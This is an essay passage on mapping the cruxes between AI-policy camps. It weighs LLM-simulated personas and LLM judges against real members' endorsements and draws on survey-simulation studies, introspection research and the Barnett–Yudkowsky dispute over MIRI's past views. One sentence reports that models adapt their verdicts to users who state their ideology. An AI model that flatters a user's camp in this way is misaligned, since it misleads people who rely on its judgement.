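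People in AI camps sign their essays, so models have plenty of insiders' writing to learn from. But critics use the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" at least as readily as members do, so a model told to answer as a doomer may draw on critics' writing. Wang and colleagues found that giving a model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", often brought its answers closer to those of real members of the group, though differences remained. A mapmaker could likewise give the model essays by Build members without naming the camp.

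More recent models have a related fault. Their simulated members agree with each other too much. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, November 2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American survey respondents and had the models answer the same questions. The table shows the results for a survey on five issues, including climate and veterans' care. Each figure is a multiple of the value for real people, so an accurate simulation would score about 1.

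| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation in answers that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, which the researchers tested in October 2026, is the most capable of the three and did worst on every measure. It answered all of a respondent's questions at once, which may have led it to make the answers consistent. The two smaller models had the same fault on the other two surveys.

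This would badly distort a crux map. A model playing each of Pause's thirty members would probably give most of them the majority answer in every row, a combination that no real member holds. If the same model then judged the map, it would approve that combination.

Telling the model to vary its answers doesn't help much. Bang and colleagues tried this, along with invented life stories and more random sampling, and found that these changes mainly made each simulated person less consistent. On Qwen, a simulated person's answers to a repeated question matched only 33–59% as well as real people's answers did ten days apart. Giving each persona lasting traits, such as little interest in politics or a more liberal view of one issue than others in the party, worked better. Even then, the simulation differed from the human sample more than a second human sample would. The method also adjusts the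 answers to match published totals for each party, so to use it on Build, a mapmaker would first have to survey Build's members.

An exaggerated imitation can still teach people whose own ideas are even further from the truth. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 500 American partisans talked for ten minutes about environmentally friendly shopping with GPT-4o, which played a typical member of the other party. On a five-point scale, real Republicans averaged 3.73 and real Democrats 4.15, a gap of 0.42. The Republican bots' answers averaged 3.08 and the Democratic bots' 4.58, a gap of 1.49.

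Democrats had started out thinking that the average Republican opposed green products, so even the exaggerated Republican was closer to the truth than their own guess. After the conversation, participants' guesses improved by 0.39 points on average. Republicans improved less because they had judged Democrats fairly accurately to begin with. A mapmaker who knows Build only from its critics might therefore learn something from a model playing a Build member. One who has already read Build's essays has less to gain, and should trust the essays over the model where they conflict.

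Language models are poor at reproducing individual people's mistakes about the other side. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (September 2026) used "digital twins", models prompted with information about real survey respondents. The real Democrats overestimated Republicans' prejudice against them by about 24 points, and the real Republicans overestimated Democrats' prejudice against them by about 25. GPT-5.4 tracked such errors best overall, but its correlations with the human answers were only 0.19 to 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. Llama 3.1 8B's were close to zero. A mapmaker who wants to know what Pause members wrongly believe about Build will therefore have to ask them.

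### Models that judge

A map's author can also ask a model whether an entry is fair, without having it pretend to belong to a camp. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), another September study, gives a reason to word that question carefully. It put political questions to ten models in language that favoured one side or the other. Changing only the contested terms moved the models' stances by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and changing the premises moved them by 1.14. The change of terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for the open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models.

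The study measured the models' own opinions, and their verdicts on a description may vary less with wording. Still, an author who asks whether an entry is fair to people who want to "block AI progress" may get a different answer from one who asks about people who want to "stop reckless AI companies". The models also adapted to users who stated their ideology, so an author who mentions belonging to Pause may get the answer Pause would like. A sensible precaution is to ask with both wordings, leave the author's camp out of the prompt, and send any entry whose verdict changes to real members of the camp it describes.

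A model may also overestimate how well people will receive text written by a model. *Can AI Debias the News?* (May 2026) tested whether a model could rewrite news to make it more acceptable to readers from the other party. The researchers then replaced the 176 Republican participants with ones simulated by OpenAI's o3-mini, each matched to a real participant's age, gender, race and attitudes. The rewriting made the real participants more receptive, but o3-mini overestimated the effect. If one model writes Build's entry and another approves it on Build's behalf, the second may similarly overestimate how acceptable the camp would find it.

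### What tests of even-handedness measure

Anthropic has made the ideological Turing test an explicit goal for its models. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) says that Claude should be able to describe each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support". The evaluation in the same document gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. A grader then judges whether the two answers are equally detailed, engaged and well supported, not whether each side would recognise its views in them.

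Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the grading, though it gave two competitors slightly higher scores than itself. No one who held the views took part in the judging, so a model could score well by writing two equally thorough caricatures.

Anthropic checked the grades with other models, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders doing a similar task agreed with each other 85% of the time. The models agreed more often than people did, but they could be consistently wrong about what a conservative or a socialist would accept. The model graders also differed on what counts as engaging with a request. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful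 and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

When 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics, they saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many of the Democrats among them agreed. They were judging slant, so the results don't show whether a model had described their own views correctly.

A second measure in Anthropic's test counts how often a model acknowledges opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers, more than any other model tested. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely to do this than Opus 4.7. Acknowledging opposing views is good when a model advises voters, but it would often give away an impostor in an ideological Turing test, because a Build member explaining why companies should keep building would seldom mention that others disagree. A mapmaker should ask the model for Build's case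 alone and present the objections separately.

### Letting the people described do the judging

Researchers often ask users whether they like a system that explains different points of view, but don't ask the people whose views it explains. *TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, June 2026) describes a tool that shows how an argument looks from six worldviews: libertarian, religious-conservative, ecological social-democrat, populist-nationalist, communist and neo-reactionary. Each worldview has a profile of values, principles and definitions. For example, freedom means the absence of coercion in the libertarian profile and the capability to flourish in the social-democrat one. A language model uses the profiles to assess whether each worldview would support a claim and explain why. Users can also chat with a bot that speaks for one of the worldviews.

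Three philosophy students assessed the profiles and the reasoning, and 52 other people from universities rated how clear and usable the tool was. The 52 rated their understanding of the disagreements 4.07 out of 5 on average, but a clear explanation of a caricature would also have scored well. Because all the participants called themselves politically centrist, the study can't show whether communists or neo-reactionaries would recognise the profiles bearing their names.

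The three students often disagreed with each other too. They rated the importance of 16 ideological dimensions to each worldview from 1 to 10, and in 39% of cases their ratings differed by at least five points. The correlation between their ratings and the scores built into the tool was only 0.33. Stieger and colleagues say they were testing whether the analyses were useful and understandable, and left testing whether they were correct for later.

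In the "Habermas machine" study, by contrast, people judged statements about their own opinions. Google DeepMind researchers published the study in *Science* in October 2024, using a system based on their language model Chinchilla. Members of a small group first wrote down their opinions on a political question. The model drafted statements meant to express the group's common ground, and the members ranked them. They then criticised the winning draft, and the model revised it. Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

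A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and it shows only that people liked one statement more than another, not that it stated their own view. The groups also contained people who disagreed with each other, so the statements were more like the shared passages of a joint map than an entry for one camp. Mapmakers could still borrow the procedure. Members of the Build camp would each write down their reasons, a model would draft the entry from them to save the author some writing, and the members would say whether it stated their own view and what was missing.

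The same members' verdicts would show how far to trust a model as a checker. Suppose members of both camps review a map of 50 entries and find 10 of them wrong. A model that hasn't seen their answers flags 16 entries, including 8 of those 10. An author with time to consult people about only 16 entries would do much better with these than with 16 chosen at random, which would contain about three errors. Of the 34 entries the model passed, two (about 6%) are wrong. Those two are worth a close look, because if both leave out a central reason, the model is probably no use for finding omissions.

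## When is a camp wrong about its own description?

Comparing a language model's verdicts with those of camp members assumes that the members are right about their own position. They usually know better than anyone else what they believe. But they may approve a description with almost no content, or give a reason that has little effect on what they recommend. They may also reject an accurate description because they dislike it.

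### Descriptions that fit everyone

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer described giving 39 students a personality test and later handing each what looked like an individual result. All 39 received the same sketch, which Forer had put together mostly from a newsstand astrology book. It described them, for example, as sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. The students rated its accuracy on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was 4.3.

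The students weren't exactly wrong, since most people are sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. But their approval didn't show how accurately the sketch described any one of them, because almost anybody would have approved it. Psychologists who repeated the exercise found that people accept a sketch more readily when it is flattering and when they believe it was written for them.

Suppose a map's entry for Build reads, "Build takes the dangers of AI seriously and wants careful people to guide its development." Nearly every Build member would accept this, and so would nearly every Pause member if the entry began with "Pause" instead. An author can test for this by showing each camp the other's entry with the names swapped. If Pause members accept Build's entry as a description of themselves, the entry doesn't show where the camps differ.

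Forer's students had no other sketch to compare with theirs, and probably few of them had written publicly about their own personalities. People who have argued about AI for years would probably notice sooner if an entry left out their argument.

### Reasons people give and reasons that move them

Members can also approve a specific description that is wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot observe what influenced their judgements and report a plausible cause instead. One of their examples is an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. Most people missed the hardest solution, tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. After several minutes Maier casually set a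 cord swinging, and people then typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even when he pressed them on how they had found it, slightly under a third mentioned the swinging cord.

Maier had first shown some of them a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he knew from other trials to be useless. Everyone in this group said the twirling weight had helped and the swinging cord had not.

In an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, people took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill that they expected to cause palpitations and trembling hands, which are common reactions to shocks. They tolerated four times as much current as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only three of the 12 the researchers interviewed said they had made that connection. When the experimenter explained the theory, people typically found it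 interesting and said it was probably true of many others, but not of them.

Build members might respond in the same way to a claim that working at AI companies had made the camp more confident that rivals would cheat. If 90% of them said this was true of most other members but not of themselves, many would have to be wrong about either themselves or the others. Asking members only about their own views is usually safer, but here it would hide the contradiction.

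How much a camp's endorsement can establish depends on how the entry is worded. If the entry is "Build members say they would support a halt that rivals kept to", members can confirm that they say this. "Build members would support a halt that rivals kept to" is a prediction about what they would do, and they can be sincere but wrong about it. Calling something a crux is also a prediction of this kind.

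This evidence doesn't show that the reasons camps give are usually false. Nisbett and Wilson thought people report their reasons accurately when the real influence is noticeable and plausible. Someone who changed their recommendation after reading a history of arms treaties can probably identify the book as a cause. Maier's subjects were explaining a sudden idea, not an argument they had defended for years. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's paper "mixed", because it was perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies but no research programme was continuing its work.

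In *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, Hurlburt worries that readers will dismiss even careful reports of inner experience because they think accurate introspection is impossible. He studies what people experience, which they may be able to report more accurately than what caused a decision. In a crux map, a camp's stated reasons are most open to doubt where another influence, such as a salary or a circle of friends, would be embarrassing or easy to overlook.

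### Accurate descriptions that a camp rejects

An author can upset a camp by spelling out what its beliefs imply. The Build camp puts the odds of successful alignment at about even and wants to keep building. Suppose the author writes that Build "accepts about a one-in-two chance that very capable AI will not do what its developers intend". The arithmetic is right, but many members would object. Some might object only because the sentence makes them sound reckless. Others might say that outside testers would catch most failures before release, so the chance of releasing such a system is much lower. This second objection reveals a belief missing from the map. Even if nobody objects, the author should label the sentence as an inference.

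People may also sincerely deny having held a view that they have since abandoned. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman on busing, the practice of sending children to schools in other areas to achieve racial integration. The researchers recorded high school students' opinions, and a week or two later put the students in groups of three who agreed with each other. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it.

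Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers. The former supporters remembered having been, on average, against busing. None of the students said the discussion had changed their mind. Students in a control group remembered their original opinions accurately. So a camp member who says "we never thought that" may be honestly mistaken, and a critic who remembers the camp saying it may be mistaken too.

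### What did MIRI use to think was hard?

A dispute about MIRI's past views began after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what users meant instead of taking their words too literally. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger somewhat more hopeful about alignment. He thought they had considered two problems hard. The first was specifying human values by producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. The second was getting an AI to care about what that function recommends. He thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first, but did not claim it had solved the second. He also wrote that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to lack an understanding of human values.

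In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said MIRI had always meant that the hard part was getting something as complicated as human values into an AI's preferences. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting. Another reader then guessed at Barnett's argument: MIRI had said it would be hard to get an explicit value function that people could use from outside the AI, and GPT-4 now provided one. Barnett called this "a reasonably accurate summary".

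Another critic in the thread told Yudkowsky that he had "very clearly" thought a major part of the problem was that AI would not understand human concepts until about the time it became superintelligent. Bensinger rejected this, citing his ten years working with Yudkowsky and Soares. He admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to master language so early. But he was fairly sure that if someone had predicted this to Yudkowsky in 2008, Yudkowsky would not have thought it solved a major part of the problem.

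One disputed text is Yudkowsky's thought experiment *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which a device can make any specified outcome happen. Its owner's mother is in a burning building, so the owner specifies that she end up far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The device has no mind and doesn't accept requests in English, so the story cannot show that a clever AI would misunderstand people. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were using it to show that, and said the example was not literally about AI. He added there that the point matters for what a superintelligence would have to want, so the story is still part of an argument about AI.

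MIRI's technical papers support Barnett better. Taylor et al. (2016), a group that included Yudkowsky, listed "specifying the right kind of objective functions" as one of two major technical obstacles to alignment. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* says that because "beneficial behavior" is difficult to specify concretely, AI systems would need a reliable way to learn what to value. Each side could cite a paper by Soares that MIRI announced in *New report* (2015). The announcement quotes the paper's warning that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". Bensinger quoted another version of the abstract, which says that even a machine that understood its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

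A 2017 agenda that Barnett quotes supports both sides within a few sentences. It says that a system clever enough to work out its intended goals must still be built to pursue them, as MIRI's defenders insisted. It then says that writing out people's full intentions for a machine is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", as Barnett argued.

On this evidence, Barnett was right that MIRI had publicly treated specification as a hard problem in itself. Bensinger later described value specification as a smallish but nontrivial part of alignment, which is hard to reconcile with calling it one of two major obstacles. He also thought MIRI's use of the term had been needlessly confusing, however. Yudkowsky and Bensinger were right that MIRI had not relied on AI failing to understand people.

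Whether GPT-4 was progress on specification depends on the standard. Barnett wanted a function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He quotes a passage from Arbital, an online reference site, with a higher standard, under which the function must yield "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory". GPT-4's answers would fall well short of that. Another commenter objected that phoning a random stranger to ask what is good would also meet Barnett's standard, and nobody thinks that would help much with alignment.

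The dispute also shows how a genuine quotation can mislead. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Barnett cited this to suggest that MIRI had expected language understanding to arrive too late to help with alignment. Another commenter supplied the surrounding text, which was about how soon a machine that understood English might be able to control the world. The exchange is some evidence of when Yudkowsky expected machines to understand language, but not of how important he thought that was for alignment.

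One reviewer of Barnett's post thought that many people, including the reviewer, had changed their minds between about 2007 and 2023, and that some had forgotten doing so. That may be true, but the busing experiment can't show that it happened to Yudkowsky. Another reviewer pointed out that someone who read his old essays in 2024 would know what they said better than someone who had read them in 2008. This is a good reason to prefer the text to anyone's memory of it, but the writers may know what they meant and what they discussed in private, which a new reader can't learn by reading it.

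A map can avoid declaring a winner by recording separately what the texts said, what their writers say they meant, and how a critic reads them:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did MIRI's texts say? | 2016: specifying the right objectives is one of two major obstacles. 2017: an AI that can work out its intended goals must also be built to pursue them |
| What does Yudkowsky say he meant? | 2023: the difficulty lay in getting complex values into an AI's preferences, not its predictions |
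| What does Barnett say MIRI believed? | 2023: it would also be hard to produce a usable function that judges outcomes as well as an ordinary person |
| What is unresolved? | Whether MIRI would have counted GPT-4's moral judgements as progress on specification |

The old dispute belongs in a historical note, separate from MIRI's present cruxes, because a reader who saw only that dispute might expect better language models to persuade MIRI. Barnett himself wrote that MIRI's current arguments matter far more than those of ten years earlier. On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the answer to *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* is that "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target."

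A year after his post, Barnett said he had been careless with his language. He restated one of his main ideas as a claim that many people working on AI safety around 2015 had expected an AI to follow its assigned goal exactly, even where that goal was flawed. A map would need a wider range of texts to support this claim than one about three people at MIRI.

Mapmakers could make such disputes easier to settle by asking camp members now what would change their minds and publishing the dated answers. Yudkowsky wished his old conversations were archived in one place so that he could show what he had expected.

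### What an endorsement is worth

A calculation with invented figures shows how much endorsement might tell a reader. Suppose that 70% of descriptions are accurate, and that camps endorse 85% of the accurate ones and 30% of the inaccurate ones. Of 1,000 descriptions, 700 are accurate, and camps endorse 595 of them. They also endorse 90 of the 300 inaccurate ones. The chance that a description is accurate is then

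after endorsement: 595 ÷ (595 + 90) ≈ 87%

after rejection: 105 ÷ (105 + 210) ≈ 33%

About one in eight endorsed descriptions would still be wrong, and a third of the rejected ones would be right. These shares also depend on the kind of description, so the next table keeps the starting figure of 70% and varies the endorsement rates, which are again invented.

| Description | Endorsed if accurate | Endorsed if inaccurate | Chance it is accurate once endorsed | Chance it is accurate once rejected |
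|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 30% | 87% | 33% |
| Vague | 90% | 80% | 72% | 54% |
| Unwelcome | 40% | 15% | 86% | 62% |

When a camp endorses a vague description of its position, the chance that the description is accurate barely rises. When a camp rejects an unwelcome description, that chance falls only from 70% to 62%. Endorsing an unwelcome description is about as informative as endorsing an ordinary one.

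If a second member independently endorsed an ordinary description, the chance would rise from 87% to 95%. But members of a camp often share flattering ideas about themselves, so further endorsements may add much less.

### A test that combines the checks

An author could test Build's entry by combining four checks. The first is to find a dated quotation for each belief in the entry and read the passage around it. The second is to ask a sample of members, not chosen for being agreeable, whether the entry states their own view.

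As a third check, the author mixes the entry with decoys, which are descriptions written to be vague, flattering or wrong. Members should know that some of the descriptions are deliberately bad, both for honesty and so that nobody later quotes a decoy as the map's account. Here are invented results from 40 members:

| Description of Build | Accept it as their own view |
|---|---|
| The map's entry: would support a halt that rivals kept to, but expects them to cheat | 33 |
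| Vague decoy: takes the dangers seriously and wants careful people in charge | 37 |
| Flattering decoy: would refuse even a halt that rivals kept to, because delay costs lives | 17 |
| Wrong-reason decoy: wants to keep building because alignment is easy | 9 |

The vague decoy gets the most votes, so a high share alone doesn't show that an entry is good. The entry's large lead over the two specific decoys is more informative. But of the 40 members, 33 accepted the entry and 17 accepted the flattering decoy, so at least ten accepted both. Those two descriptions contradict each other about a halt that rivals kept to, so the author should ask these members which one they meant.

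Members accepted the two specific decoys 26 times out of a possible 80, about a third. With results like these, the author could roughly estimate how often Build endorses inaccurate descriptions and use that figure in the calculation instead of the invented 30%. But if the decoys are absurd, members will reject them easily and the entry will look better than it is.

The fourth check is a blind comparison, in which members try to pick out the map's entry from their own side's statements.

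| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dated quotations | Positions nobody has stated, and views that have changed | Reasons too obvious to publish, and context the author didn't read |
| Endorsement shares | Wrong reasons, wrong confidence and composites | Vague or flattering descriptions, and influences members haven't noticed |
| Decoys | Members who approve anything agreeable | Mistakes about themselves that members share |
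| Blind comparison | Real reasons given the wrong weight | Central reasons left out |

If members reject an entry that quotations support, they may have changed their minds, and the map can show both views with their dates. If members accept a belief that none of them has published, the map can include it with the number of members who confirmed it.

An entry could pass all four checks and still be wrong about what motivates the camp if its members share a mistaken idea of their own motives.

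### Should predictions decide instead?

Someone persuaded by the evidence on introspection might therefore judge a map by how well it predicts camps' recommendations, and ignore what the camps think of it. For example, according to the map, Build would support a halt that rivals kept to. So if rivals signed a treaty and inspectors confirmed for several years that they were obeying it, Build members should come to support a halt. If most of them instead found a new reason to keep building, the entry would have been wrong, even if every member had endorsed it. Flattering a camp wouldn't make the predictions more accurate, and testing them could reveal an influence that members sincerely deny.

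But different explanations often predict the same recommendation. On one map, Build members might keep building because they expect rivals to cheat, and on another, because they want to protect their jobs. Both explanations correctly predict what Build recommends today. They differ only on what Build would recommend if a treaty worked, and readers might wait decades for such a treaty.

MIRI's response to GPT-4 shows that even an event may not settle whether a camp describes its own position correctly. A map that listed AI's poor understanding of language as a crux for MIRI would have predicted a marked fall in MIRI's concern, which didn't happen. This fits Bensinger's account that language was never a major part of the problem, but it would also fit if MIRI had once relied on AI's poor understanding of language as a reason for concern and later replaced it with another. Only older texts can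 help distinguish these accounts, and people already disagree about how to read them.

An experiment could test predictions sooner. An author could randomly divide 100 Build members into two groups of 50. One group reads a scenario in which rivals have kept a treaty for five years, and the other reads the same scenario except that the rivals have cheated. Each member then says what governments should do. If 35 in the first group and six in the second recommend a halt, rivals' compliance affects the camp's recommendation, and the author has learned this without asking members to explain their reasons. A second pair of scenarios could vary how hard alignment is, which, according to the map, would make no difference to Build.

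Nisbett and Wilson also compared groups who had received different information, to find influences that people could not report. In this experiment, members would still be answering about imaginary events, and they might recommend something else if a real treaty put their jobs at risk. The experiment also would not reveal a reason that nobody had put into a scenario, so the author would still have to ask members what was missing.
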